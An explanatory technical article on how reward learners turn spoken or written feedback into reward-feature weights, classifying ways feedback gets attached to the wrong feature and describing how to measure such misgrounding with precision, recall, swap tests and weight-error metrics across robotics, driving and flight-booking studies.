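# When language feedback is attached to the wrong reward feature

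## How an utterance becomes a reward weight, and what counts as the wrong feature

Reward learning from language is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from what they say. The machine represents what it infers as a reward, a number that scores each situation or course of action, and then acts to make that number high. Much of the work belongs to robotics, where it builds on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of the desired behaviour. Many different rewards fit the same demonstration. A spoken remark can narrow the choice if the learner connects it with the right part of the scene.

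*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee over a table, with a laptop on the table and a person sitting nearby. When the arm swings across the laptop, the user says "Stay away." The user means the laptop, but the words could also refer to the table or the person. The learner takes them to mean the table, so the arm then lifts the mug high above the tabletop but still passes straight over the laptop.

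### The linear reward

A reward feature is a measured quantity of a situation or trajectory that can enter the reward. In the coffee scene φ₁ might be the horizontal distance from the mug to the laptop, and φ₂ the height of the mug above the table. Each feature has a weight, the number that fixes how much, and in which direction, the feature counts. The reward is the weighted sum:

R = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Kφ_K

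Suppose the arm can go over the laptop with the mug held high (φ₁ = 0 m, φ₂ = 0.5 m) or around it with the mug low (φ₁ = 0.4 m, φ₂ = 0.1 m). With weights (10, 0), the two routes score 0 and 4, so the arm goes around. With weights (0, 10), they score 5 and 1, so the arm carries the coffee over the laptop. You can't tell from the weights alone that the second pair is wrong, because it would be a good reward for someone who wanted to protect the table.

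Real feature lists are often not much longer. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses six features for a simulated car: how close its speed is to the target, how well it keeps to its lane, whether it stays on the road, and its distance from traffic cones, other cars and puddles. On the busiest road, the simulated driver's true weights are 50 for other cars, 40 for cones, 20 for staying on the road, 5 for speed, 3 for puddles and 2.5 for the lane. If a remark about cones is attached to the puddle feature, it raises the weight on something this driver hardly cares about and leaves the cone weight, the second most important, unchanged.

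### From a remark to a weight

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) made explicit the step from speech to reward weights. Most earlier systems expected one kind of input, such as commands. Sumers and colleagues wanted to learn from whatever people said, so they used aspect-based sentiment analysis, a technique also used on customer reviews, which separates how favourable a sentence is from what it is about.

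An utterance, meaning one piece of spoken or written feedback, thus yields a sentiment ζ and a target vector f. The sentiment is a signed number, positive for praise and negative for complaint. The target vector has one entry per reward feature and records how strongly the utterance concerns each. Filling in f is the act of grounding: deciding which reward feature or features the utterance is about. The model then links the two quantities to the unknown weights:

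ζ ~ N(f·w, σ²)

A remark's sentiment equals the reward of the thing it is about, give or take noise with variance σ². A teacher who values pink squares at 8 will tend to describe them with a sentiment near 8.

The learner runs this backwards. It starts with a Gaussian belief over the weights, made up of a best guess μ and a covariance matrix Σ that holds the uncertainty. It treats every remark as one more data point in a linear regression, with f as the inputs, ζ as the outcome and w as the coefficients to find. After a remark the best guess becomes

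μ + Σf (ζ − f·μ) / (f·Σf + σ²).

The term ζ − f·μ is the gap between the sentiment the teacher expressed and what the learner expected. The vector Σf distributes that gap among the features. A feature with a zero in f gets no share unless earlier remarks have made its weight correlated with the weight of a feature whose entry in f is nonzero.

Sumers and colleagues start every weight at 0 with variance 25, which puts the true value between −10 and 10 with a probability of about 95%, and they set σ² to 0.5. If a remark with ζ = 10 concerns only feature 1, so that f = (1, 0, …, 0), the weight of feature 1 moves from 0 to 25 × 10 / (25 + 0.5) = 9.80, and its variance falls from 25 to 0.49. Every other weight stays at 0 with variance 25.

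So one sentence almost completely determines a weight, even when f is wrong. The formula allows for noise in the sentiment through the variance σ², but it treats the target as known. If the teacher had meant feature 2, the weight on feature 1 would still go to 9.80 with a variance of 0.49, and the weight on feature 2 would still be 0.

### Three forms of feedback

To study how people teach in their own words, Sumers and colleagues recruited 208 people online through Amazon Mechanical Turk and put them into 104 pairs. In each pair, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points each. Colour determined whether an object gained or lost points, and shape determined how many. The objects lay in four corners, five to a corner, and the learner had time to visit only one. Only the teacher could see the values, and after watching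 the learner, the teacher wrote whatever seemed useful. Each pair played ten episodes, producing 1,040 messages in total.

The messages fall into three forms, which the model handles by filling in f from three different places:

- Evaluative feedback judges what the learner has just done ("good job"). The learner counts the features in its own last trajectory and uses the counts as f.
- Imperative feedback names what the learner should have done ("you should have gone left"). The learner works out which actions the words pick out, here the objects on the left, and counts the features found there.
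- Descriptive feedback talks about the features themselves ("pink squares are good"). The learner puts a 1 for each feature the words name and a 0 for the rest.

The learner then scales f so that its entries sum to 1, which gives all three forms equal influence. Suppose it has collected three pink squares and one blue circle, and the teacher's praise has a sentiment of 10. The scaled target vector is 0.75 for pink squares and 0.25 for blue circles. With the variances above, the weight of pink squares rises to 11.63 and that of blue circles to 3.88. This split comes entirely from the context (the behaviour and surroundings that the utterance is about), not from the word "good".

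Evaluative remarks appeared in 63% of episodes, descriptive ones in 34% and imperative ones in 6%. The figures add up to more than 100% because a teacher could mix forms within an episode. Teachers tended to describe at first and to switch to praise and criticism as the learner's score improved. These shares are estimates from an automatic classifier that Sumers and colleagues trained on 685 hand-labelled utterances. It reached a weighted F1 score of 0.86, where 1 would mean no mistakes. Even allowing for classifier error, evaluative remarks, whose words name no feature, were the most common form in this corpus.

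The learner rates each utterance between −1 and 1 using VADER, a ready-made tool for scoring the sentiment of social-media posts, then multiplies the rating by 30, so "I think Yellow is bad" scores −16. It identifies colours and shapes using lists of synonyms ("pink", "magenta", "purple", "violet"), and corners using a similar list. A second version of the learner adds rules for remarks without a clear sentiment and for features that the teacher doesn't mention.

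When Sumers and colleagues paired new teachers with the simpler version, it earned 34.7% of the highest possible score over the ten levels; the second version earned 42.8%. Human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their own score, reached 44.3%. The approach works, although the game score doesn't measure how often f was right. Sumers and colleagues also trained a small neural network that maps the words and the trajectory directly to nine weights, and it did about as well as the simpler version, at 35.0%. But the network has no separate f to inspect, so an auditor can only find out which features it links to a remark by feeding it remarks and looking at the weights it produces.

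### Relevance masks

Synonym lists are enough for three colours and three shapes, but not for a kitchen or a road, where people will say "that thing" or "construction zones". More recent systems give a language model the utterance and some description of the scene. The model returns a relevance mask, a list of zeros and ones showing which features, or which parts of the state, the utterance makes relevant. The mask serves the same purpose as the target vector but holds less detail. It can mark pink squares and blue circles, but it cannot record that the remark concerns pink squares three times as much as blue circles.

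QuickLAP, by Abi Nader and colleagues, is a clear example because it separates the choice of feature from everything else. The user nudges the steering wheel and speaks at the same time. One call to a language model receives the user's words and the change the nudge produced in each of six features, and returns a mask that marks the relevant features. The prompt includes a warning that a feature may be irrelevant even if its value changed a great deal. A second call then proposes a shift in each feature's weight and a confidence between 0 and 1. The mask controls how freely each weight can move. With the published settings, the prior variance is about 1 for a marked feature and about one millionth for an unmarked one, so an unmarked feature's weight barely moves unless the second call returns a confidence very close to 1.

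Other designs learn the direction and size of the weights from behaviour instead. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that queries a language model once per feature to decide whether the feature is still relevant after the user's correction. FLEX drops the features that aren't and learns the weights of the rest from demonstrations. The method explicitly assumes that a correction shows which features matter but not how much they matter.

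In *Masked IRL*, Hwang and colleagues mask the raw state, which for the coffee task is a list of 19 numbers such as the positions of the mug, the laptop and the person. Their reward is a neural network rather than a weighted sum. During training they disturb the components that the mask marks 0 and penalise the network whenever this changes its reward. A wrong mask does the same kind of damage as a wrong f in the linear case, because it trains the network to ignore something the user cares about or fails to stop it from relying on something the user doesn't care about. All three systems get their masks from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, so the specific mistakes reported for them come from a model well behind the current ones.

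### What counts as the wrong feature

Misgrounding means grounding an utterance to a set of features other than the one the speaker meant. Let M be the set of features the speaker meant, and G the set the learner marks, either with non-zero entries in the target vector or with ones in the mask. The learner has misgrounded the utterance whenever G differs from M. That can happen in three ways:

- Substitution: G contains a feature the speaker did not mean and lacks one the speaker did. The user means the laptop, and the learner marks the table.
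- An extra feature: G contains everything in M and something besides. The user means the laptop, and the learner marks the laptop and the table.
- A missed feature: G contains nothing foreign but leaves out part of M. The user wants the mug kept upright and away from the laptop, and the learner marks only the laptop.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, describe a case in which a learner can substitute one feature for another. A person who wants a box big enough for toys compares pairs of videos, each pair showing a large red box and a small blue one, and always picks the large red box. A learner that credits redness fits all of these choices, but picks the small red box when it is shown one beside a large blue box. The choices alone cannot separate colour from size, but a stated reason, "because it picks up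 the large box", can. If the learner still puts the weight on colour after receiving that reason, the fault lies in the grounding.

In an example from QuickLAP, a driver steers clear of a cone and a puddle and says "Stay away!", and the mask may mark both. If the driver minded only the cone, the puddle is an extra feature. Abi Nader and colleagues expect the later call to limit the harm, since a vague remark should yield a moderate confidence and a cautious shift, but the mask is still wrong. Extra features also persist when the user speaks plainly. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang and colleagues found that with clear instructions the language model marked every relevant part of the state and some irrelevant parts too.

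Whether a feature is wrong depends on what the speaker meant, and the words are only evidence of that. A user who says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" may mean just the laptop or electronics in general. FLEX assumes the wider meaning and broadens the feature to cover phones as well. This adds something unwanted if the user meant just the laptop, but a feature limited to the laptop would be too narrow if the user meant electronics in general. Similarly, the evaluative rule of Sumers and colleagues applies "good job" to everything the learner collected. That is correct if the teacher was praising the whole collection, but it is an extra-feature error if the teacher was pleased about the pink squares and merely tolerated the blue circle. Classifying such cases requires an independent record of the speaker's intention.

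Sometimes the learner cannot reach M because the feature the speaker has in mind is not on its list. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* sorts faulty lists into incomplete, over-specified and wrongly abstracted ones. A wrongly abstracted list might track one laptop when the user cares about all electronics. These faults exist before anybody speaks, but if the list is incomplete, even the best reader of the remark will misground it, because the only choices are to mark nothing or to mark the nearest feature available.

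Several other errors produce a bad weight even when the feedback is attached to the right feature. They need different repairs, and an auditor who classifies them as misgrounding will look for the fault in the wrong component.

A learner can pick the right feature but give its weight the wrong sign. The correct sign depends on how the feature is defined, and conventions differ. The simulated users in *Masked IRL* have a positive weight on an object when they want the mug close to it, so "stay away from the laptop" calls for a negative weight. QuickLAP rewards safe distance from cones, so "stay away from the cones" calls for a positive one. A learner that mixes up the two conventions identifies the object the user meant but moves towards it. People can also contradict themselves. One participant in the QuickLAP driving study told the car to stay away from an obstacle while mistakenly steering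 towards it, so the instruction and the steering involved the same feature but opposite directions. Learners also seem to struggle with complaints. The neural network of Sumers and colleagues mishandled descriptive remarks with a negative sentiment, a pattern they call rare in human teaching, though the failure could involve the sign, the feature or both.

Another case is an update that changes the right feature's weight by the wrong amount. A user who says "Stay even further away from the laptop" is asking for a larger weight on a feature the learner already has. By assumption, FLEX uses such a remark only to confirm that the laptop matters, so any increase in the weight has to come from a new demonstration. QuickLAP takes the size of the change from the words but caps it at five times the change that the user's nudge produced in the feature. If a driver barely touches the wheel but urgently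 asks for more room around the cones, QuickLAP will make only a small adjustment to the correct weight.

The last related error is mistaking one form of feedback for another, which can cause misgrounding but is not a type of it. In the earlier example, the learner has collected three pink squares and one blue circle. The teacher says "pink squares are good", again with a sentiment of 10. If the learner reads this as a description, the weight on pink squares becomes 9.80 and the weight on blue circles stays at 0. If the classifier labels it evaluative feedback, f comes from the trajectory and the weights become 11.63 and 3.88, so blue circles gain weight even though the teacher never mentioned them. If the learner had collected only pink squares, both readings would have given the same f, and the mistake would have had no effect.

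A subtler error is to misjudge how widely a remark applies. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) simulate a guide who helps a novice choose mushrooms. The guide can give an instruction, which picks out one mushroom to take, or a description, which gives the value of one feature, such as green or spotted. Guides who care only about the current patch often give instructions, or exaggerate descriptions to get that one choice right, while guides who care about many later patches describe truthfully. A listener can use this pattern to infer general values from an instruction, but only with a correct idea of how far ahead the guide is looking. When the guide was considering only one choice and the listener assumed a longer view, the listener overgeneralised and did worse on later patches than one who took every remark literally. Letting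 the listener infer the guide's horizon along with the values reduced this risk. The simulations involved no human guides, but they show how "take that one" can become a lasting weight on spots when the speaker had no view about spots.

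## Measuring how often the wrong feature is chosen

To measure misgrounding, an auditor collects a sample of utterances, finds out which features each speaker meant, and compares them with the features the learner marked. Finding out what the speaker meant is the hardest part, because the learner's records contain only the words, the context and the features it marked.

### Labels for what the speaker meant

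An intended-feature label records which feature or features a speaker meant by an utterance. It can come from a preference the experimenter assigned, from the speaker, or from outside annotators who read the utterance later.

In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) assigned preferences to one player, the customer, in a flight-booking game. The customer saw weights for eight features of a flight: its price, its number of stops, the length of its longest stop, how long before a meeting it arrived, and whether it belonged to American, Delta, JetBlue or Southwest. The experimenters drew each weight at random from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The customer then described the flight they wanted to an assistant, who could not see the weights.

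This gives the auditor the exact preference, but not a label for each utterance. On average, 6.4 of the eight weights are nonzero, but few people mention six features at once. One customer typed "one stop that is short", which refers to the number of stops and their length. If the auditor treats every feature with a nonzero weight as intended, a learner that correctly marks those two will seem to have missed about four others. The simplest remedy is to assign preferences that involve only one feature. Otherwise, customers must note which weights each message was meant to convey.

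The game sets customers' preferences with random weights instead of using people's own, so some customers like paying more. A learner that assumes people want cheap flights will therefore do worse in the game than with real travellers. Lin and colleagues leave the study of people's real preferences to future work.

For real preferences, the auditor can ask speakers which features they meant. This comes closest to the definition of the intended set, but people can misreport their own choices. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people compared pairs of AI responses and picked the better one. On four trials per person, the study then presented the rejected response as the one they had picked and asked them to justify it. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and some cited details of the wrong response in their justifications. People probably remember what they meant by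 their own remark better than they remember unfamiliar text, so the figure doesn't transfer directly. It still suggests that having speakers choose from the full feature list immediately after speaking, before they see what the learner chose, is safer than showing them the learner's guess and asking, "You meant the table, didn't you?" The auditor can also offer a deliberately wrong feature on a few trials and count how often speakers accept it.

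Sometimes the speaker hasn't decided which feature they mean. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point to decades of behavioural research in which people made up preferences on the spot and interpreted identical questions differently. Someone who says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" may not have thought about phones until the auditor asks. Repeating the question on another day will expose some of these cases, because a speaker without a settled view is more likely to change their answer.

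Asking speakers which features matter seems to add little time or frustration. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 36 people in which one group chose between mushrooms and another also compared the mushrooms' features and described which ones mattered. The second group did not take significantly longer or report significantly more frustration. With only 12 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest increase in either.

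Outside annotators are the only option when the speakers are no longer available, as with old logs. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well outsiders recover what a writer had in mind. The researchers asked 123 social-media users to label 729 of their own posts with any of 27 emotions or "neutral", then had other people label the same posts. Annotators who shared the author's age group, gender and race reached an F1 of 0.32, and annotators who differed on at least two of these reached 0.28. Language models from 2024 scored 0.40. Emotions are harder to identify than objects on a table, and 28 overlapping categories leave more room for error than a short feature list. But annotators can also misread vague remarks about objects. Three of them might agree that "Stay away" referred to the person when the speaker meant the laptop.

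If the annotator is a language model, it may misread feedback in the same ways as the learner, and the audit would then count their shared mistakes as correct. Outside labels are most useful alongside assigned preferences. If annotators can recover the assigned feature but the learner cannot, the learner has room to improve. If neither can, the utterance and its context may not contain enough information to identify it.

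### Scoring the learner's choices

As before, M is the set of features the speaker meant and G is the set the learner marked. Exact match is the share of utterances for which G = M, and the misgrounding rate is 1 minus that share. Three other scores give partial credit:

- Precision = |G ∩ M| / |G|, the share of marked features that the speaker meant.
- Recall = |G ∩ M| / |M|, the share of meant features that the learner marked.
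- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low whenever either of the two is low.

If the user means the laptop and the learner marks both the laptop and the table, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. High recall with low precision suggests that the learner marked extra features. If it marks only the table, all three scores are 0. If the user wants the mug kept upright and away from the laptop, and the learner marks only the laptop, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. High precision with low recall suggests that the learner missed features.

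Recall means little by itself, because a learner that marks all six features after every remark has perfect recall. If each remark refers to only one feature, that learner's precision is 0.17 and its F1 is 0.29.

Before scoring, the auditor needs to decide how large an entry in a target vector must be to count as a mark, since the vector can contain tiny entries. The auditor also needs to decide how to handle utterances for which the learner marks nothing, where precision is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Pooling the marks from all utterances before calculating precision avoids this problem but gives more influence to utterances with many marks.

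As an invented example, suppose an auditor collects 200 utterances addressed to the coffee-carrying robot. Each speaker meant exactly one object, and the learner marked either one object or two. The auditor sets the intended features against the chosen ones:

| Speaker meant | Laptop only | Table only | Person only | Meant object plus one other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 62 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 80 |
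| Table | 2 | 54 | 0 | 4 | 60 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 54 | 4 | 60 |

The learner was right 170 times and wrong 30 times, a misgrounding rate of 15%. Of the errors, 14 were substitutions and 16 were extra features. The learner made 216 marks, 186 of them correct, which gives a pooled precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.93. These scores don't show which features it confused. In nine of the 14 substitutions it marked the table when the speaker meant the laptop, and it made the opposite mistake only twice, so the auditor should start with the laptop remarks.

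A different sample of 200 would give a somewhat different rate. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty, and unlike the simplest textbook interval it never extends below zero when errors are rare. For an observed rate p in n utterances it is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.15 and n = 200, the interval runs from about 10.7% to 20.6%. Individual rows are less certain. The learner misgrounded 22.5% of laptop remarks (interval 15% to 33%) and 10% of table remarks (5% to 20%), so the evidence that it handles laptop remarks worse is only suggestive.

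The formula assumes that the utterances are independent. If 20 people contributed ten utterances each, some speakers will probably be harder to understand than others, and errors will tend to cluster in their utterances. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the outcomes for one speaker's utterances reduces the 200 utterances to the equivalent of about 105 independent ones, which widens the interval to roughly 9% to 23%.

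### Swap tests

A learner can choose the right feature without using the words. If a user steers the arm around the laptop while saying "Stay away from the laptop", the movement alone may be enough to identify the feature. Swap tests separate the effects of the words and the movement by changing one and keeping the other fixed.

In a word swap, the auditor keeps the context fixed and changes the named feature. The learner receives the same recorded movement twice, once with "Stay away from the laptop" and once with "Stay away from the person". The feature it marks should change from the laptop to the person. If it marks the laptop both times, the learner is relying on the movement. The recorded movement should keep clear of both the laptop and the person. Otherwise it contradicts one of the sentences, and a learner that treats that sentence as a mistake isn't clearly wrong.

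A context swap keeps the words fixed and changes the movement. If the user says only "Stay away", the learner should choose different features for a movement that avoids the laptop and one that avoids the person. If the user says "Stay away from the laptop", it should choose the laptop for both movements. The auditor should count passes separately for vague and explicit remarks, since a learner that always follows the movement would pass with vague remarks and fail with explicit ones.

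In a word swap, the auditor writes the names into the sentences, so nobody has to recall what they meant. Lin and colleagues made similar substitutions while training their model. In customers' messages they replaced "jetblue", for example, with "southwest", "american" or "delta", so that the model would learn to tell the real message from the altered one. They found that this helped them train on a fairly small dataset. An auditor could use the same altered messages to test whether the learned preference moves to the new airline.

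Sometimes the auditor can predict the result of a swap test from the learner's design. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang and colleagues ask a language model for the relevance mask using a prompt that contains the instruction and a general description of the scene, but not the demonstration. If the instruction in that prompt is just "Stay away", changing the demonstration cannot change the mask, apart from random variation in the model's answers. The demonstration can affect the mask only through a separate clarification step, which rewrites the instruction before the model produces the mask.

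### Ambiguous instructions to a robot arm

None of the studies closest to this problem reports a general misgrounding rate, meaning the share of ordinary remarks, across many speakers and scenes, that a learner attaches to the wrong set of features. Their related figures are not comparable, because one study scores parts of a robot's state, another scores predicted choices of flight, and a third requires both topic and sentiment to match. The rate also depends on the mix of remarks. If a learner misgrounds 5% of clear remarks and 40% of vague ones, its overall rate is 8.5% when a tenth of the remarks are vague and 22.5% when half of them are.

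The most direct measurement comes from Hwang and colleagues, who simulated the coffee-carrying arm. They used six preferences, each for staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person, with 10 demonstrations per preference. They generated incomplete instructions that left out either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). They did not test preferences for several features at once, because an instruction with several omissions would sound unnatural.

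GPT-4o turned each instruction into a mask over the 19 state components. Hwang and colleagues compared this with an oracle mask, which they made from the simulated user's true preference. They repeated the comparison after clarification, and again with instructions that were clear from the start. For the clarification step, GPT-5 received the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two endpoints, with each path given as 19 numbers at 21 moments. It had to work out how the demonstration departed from the shortest path and return one or two explicit commands, such as "Stay away from the laptop". The averages over five runs were:

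| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
| Clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

GPT-4o's main error was marking components that did not matter. These averages imply that, for every 100 components that mattered, it marked about 91 of them plus 80 extras when the instructions were ambiguous. After clarification it marked about 88 plus 37 extras, and with clear instructions it marked all 100 plus 27 extras. Recall fell by 0.028 after clarification, although Hwang and colleagues describe clarification as improving every measure. The drop is about the size of its uncertainty, so it may be due to chance.

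These scores apply to components of the state, not to named features, so they can be misleading. Suppose the horizontal distance between the mug and the laptop depends on four components, the two horizontal coordinates of each object. A mask that marks the person's horizontal coordinates instead of the laptop's still includes the mug's, so it scores 0.5 on precision and recall even though it identifies the wrong object. A mask that marks the right four components plus the heights of the mug and the laptop has a precision of only 0.67, although it identifies the right object. A precision of 0.531 therefore doesn't mean that the model interpreted about half of the ambiguous instructions correctly. Measuring that share would require translating each mask back into objects and scoring those.

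Hwang and colleagues also scored the clarified commands directly. They found that 76.4% of answers were correct, counting an answer as correct if any of its commands matched the true one. GPT-5 returned 1.12 commands on average, so if it always gave one or two as instructed, about 12% of its answers contained two. Each preference concerned only one object, so the second command in those answers was unnecessary. The share of answers with only the right command must therefore be between about 64% and 76%. Random guessing would get the missing object right one time in three and the missing relation right one time in two.

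That accuracy figure also combines two errors, choosing the wrong feature and choosing the wrong sign. The instruction "Table" already names the object, so if GPT-5 rewrites it as "Stay away from the table" when the user wanted the mug close, only the sign is wrong. Only the instructions that don't name an object test whether GPT-5 chooses the right feature, and Hwang and colleagues don't report a separate accuracy for them.

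They then trained reward models on the instructions and tested how often each model ranked two movements correctly. Clarification helped every method they tried on new preferences. Masked IRL with clarified instructions was right 21.4% more often than an unmasked learner with ambiguous instructions, a gain that reflects both masking and clarification. The clarified instructions came from the most accurate of the five rounds, so a typical round would probably give a smaller gain.

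### Flight preferences in customers' own words

Scripted instructions leave out much of the variety of real speech. Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 messages from people over 813 games of their flight-booking game. Their model uses each message to infer which of the three flights on offer the customer is asking for, and also treats the words as a direct description of what the customer likes. They tested the inferred weights on 1,000 random sets of three flights, counting how often those weights led to the same choice as the customer's true weights.

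The full model was right 59.1% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. With only the direct descriptions, accuracy was 57.8%, and with only the requested flights it was 52.8%. Lin and colleagues also built oracle models that were given the exact values of some weights and no information about the rest. Accuracy was 51.5% with two randomly chosen weights and 60.2% with three. The messages were therefore about as useful as the exact values of three of the eight weights.

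The model may not have attached the messages to three correct features, since rough knowledge of all eight could produce the same result. The result is also likely to be optimistic, because Lin and colleagues tested the model on the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the two players had understood each other best.

Their examples show that a remark can mention a feature without expressing a preference about it. A customer who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue, or may mention the airline only to identify the flight. In the second case, raising the weight on JetBlue is an extra-feature error. When Lin and colleagues used whichever of the two simpler models had done better in each round, accuracy rose to 62.9%. Knowing how a customer was using the words might therefore help, but the real gain would probably be smaller, because choosing the better model after seeing the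 results also benefits from luck.

Some of the error in the learned preferences also comes from misidentifying the requested flight, before the model infers anything about that flight's features. The part of the model that matches a message to a flight was right 74% of the time. After six messages, leaving out the rounds it got wrong increased the full model's lead over the description-only model by four percentage points.

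Peng and colleagues reused 20 of these assigned preferences, together with the customers' descriptions. GPT-4 converted each description into a mask marking which of the eight features were relevant. If the mask marked price as irrelevant, Peng and colleagues assumed that a customer who preferred flight A to flight B would still prefer A if the two flights exchanged prices. This let them generate many extra comparisons from each real one. The resulting learner needed fewer examples to learn an accurate reward than one trained only on the original comparisons.

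The improvement suggests that the masks were right often enough to be useful, but the learner also used separate questions about individual features, which may account for some of it. Peng and colleagues report no accuracy for the masks and acknowledge that they assumed the grounding was correct. A missed feature could do considerable damage. If the mask left out price but the customer did care about it, every generated comparison that exchanges the prices could favor the wrong option.

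### Target extraction in reviews

The target vector comes from aspect-based sentiment analysis, which has much larger collections of labelled sentences. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 924 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the easier task, a model must identify each topic in a sentence (food, service, ambience, price or the restaurant in general) and the sentiment towards it. In the harder task, it must also identify the exact phrase that names the target.

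LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, did best of the models tested on the harder task. Trained on expert labels, it reached an F1 of 0.715 there and 0.864 on the easier task. The easier task is closer to choosing a reward feature because it involves choosing a topic from a fixed list, but its score also depends on getting the sentiment right. The harder task adds errors that have little to do with understanding, such as including one word too many in the target phrase. When the two expert annotators reviewed their labels, they revised 48 sentences, changing only where a phrase began or ended.

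Before resolving their disagreements, the two experts agreed with each other at an F1 of 0.872 on the easier task and 0.722 on the harder one. The model was therefore about as close to the final labels as the experts had been to each other. Other annotators agreed far less, with students reaching 0.505 on the harder task and crowdworkers 0.324. On the easier task, two students labeled topics "neutral" when the sentence never mentioned them, which in a grounding audit would add extra features to the intended set.

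High agreement did not guarantee good labels. Repeated runs of another language model agreed with one another at 0.902 on the harder task, but LLaMA scored only 0.662 when Donhauser and colleagues trained it on those labels, compared with 0.693 when they trained it on the students' labels. An auditor who labels utterances with several runs of one language model should expect the same problem.

Restaurant reviews are also an easier setting for grounding than a robot's workspace. Even "It tasted really good", which doesn't name the food, contains a verb that indicates the topic. "Stay away" contains no such word, and its meaning may depend on a movement that a text-only system can't detect. The results also come from one language and one subject.

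### Normalized weight error

Many reward-learning experiments skip the grounding step and measure how close the final weights are to the true ones. Abi Nader and colleagues do this for QuickLAP with what they call normalized mean squared error, or normalized weight error in the terms used here. It first scales both weight vectors to unit length:

error = (1/K) ‖ŵ/‖ŵ‖ − w/‖w‖‖²

Here ŵ is the learned weight vector, w is the true one and K is the number of features. The scaling removes differences in the vectors' overall size, which makes sense because doubling every weight in a linear reward doesn't change which action scores highest.

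Take two features with true weights (10, 0). If the learner puts everything on the wrong feature, its weights are (0, 10). The scaled vectors are (0, 1) and (1, 0), the squared differences add up to 2, and dividing by the two features gives an error of 1.0. Other mistakes score as follows:

| Learned weights | What went wrong | Error |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | Full substitution | 1.0 |
| (5, 5) | Even split with an extra feature | 0.29 |
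| (−10, 0) | Right feature, wrong sign | 2.0 |
| (2, 0) | Right feature, weight too small | 0 |

The learner with the largest error chose the right feature, while a learner that spread the weight over an extra feature has a much smaller error. An auditor who sees only the error therefore can't tell whether to fix the grounding or the sign.

The error also depends on the number of features. If the designers add four irrelevant features and the learner correctly gives them zero weight, the same full substitution scores 0.33 instead of 1.0. Scores from two-feature and six-feature problems are therefore not on the same scale.

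The importance of the features affects the error even more. The simulated driver in QuickLAP has a weight of 40 on cones but only 3 on puddles and 2.5 on the lane. If a learner swaps the weights for cones and puddles but gets everything else right, the error is 0.10. If it swaps those for puddles and the lane instead, the error is about 0.00002. Each learner has confused one pair of features, but the second mistake does almost no harm. The error therefore helps an auditor judge how serious a mistake is, but it is a poor count of how many mistakes there were.

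Later parts of the learner can change the error without changing the grounding. On one simulated road, two versions of QuickLAP that used the same masking step had errors of 0.08 and 0.30, because only the better one also took the size and direction of the weight changes from the user's words. Misgrounded remarks can also cancel out, for example when one wrongly raises the weight on puddles and a later one wrongly lowers it. Calculating the error requires the true weights, so an auditor can do it with assigned preferences but not with logs from real users, whose true weights are unrecorded.

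## Utterances that do not say what they refer to

The scripted instructions for the robot arm left out either an object or a relation. People leave out more in ordinary speech because they expect the listener to have seen what they saw. The learner has to fill the gap from another source, such as its list of features, the movement or an earlier remark, and the source it uses largely determines which wrong feature it picks.

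### What a remark can leave open

The instruction "Stay away" does not name the object to avoid. A learner that receives only the words tends to mark several candidates, as GPT-4o did with the ambiguous instructions of Hwang and colleagues. A learner that also receives the movement is more likely to choose whichever feature the movement changed most, even if that change was a side effect. For example, if the user steers the arm around the laptop and the detour brings the mug closer to the person, the path is consistent with wanting to avoid the laptop, to stay near the person, or both. An auditor can compare each wrong mark with the size of that feature's change. If the wrong marks fall mostly on the features that changed most, the learner is following the movement. If they are unrelated to the changes, it is probably guessing from the words.

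"Table" names an object but not the relation. Usually this means the learner can get only the sign wrong, but it can also misground the utterance when several features involve the same object. One simulation by Hwang and colleagues has separate features for the mug's distance from the person and its distance from the person's face. A user who just says "Person" could mean either, and a learner that matches nouns will probably mark both. To find such errors, the auditor can group the features that share an object and check whether the learner always marks the whole group when given a bare noun.

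The listener has to use the scene or an earlier sentence to work out what phrases such as "that thing" and "it" refer to. *Take That for Me* (2025) deals with a hard case, in which a person asks a robot to take "that" and the object is out of the robot's view. The system first tries to identify the object and generates a question only if it fails. A reward learner without this fallback has to choose something on its list, and is likely to choose a nearby or prominent object. It may also link "it" to an object mentioned earlier. If the user says "The laptop is new" and later, as the mug tilts, "Keep it level", the learner may attach the second remark to the laptop. To check whether the pronoun caused the error, the auditor can replace the pronoun with the noun the speaker meant, run the remark again, and see whether the error disappears.

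"That was too close" does not specify which moment it refers to. Suppose the arm carries the mug past the laptop and, three seconds later, past the person. The user is complaining about the laptop, but by the time the learner has processed the speech, the mug is beside the person. A learner that pairs the words with the current scene will link the complaint to the person, while one that pairs them with the whole trajectory will link it to both the laptop and the person.

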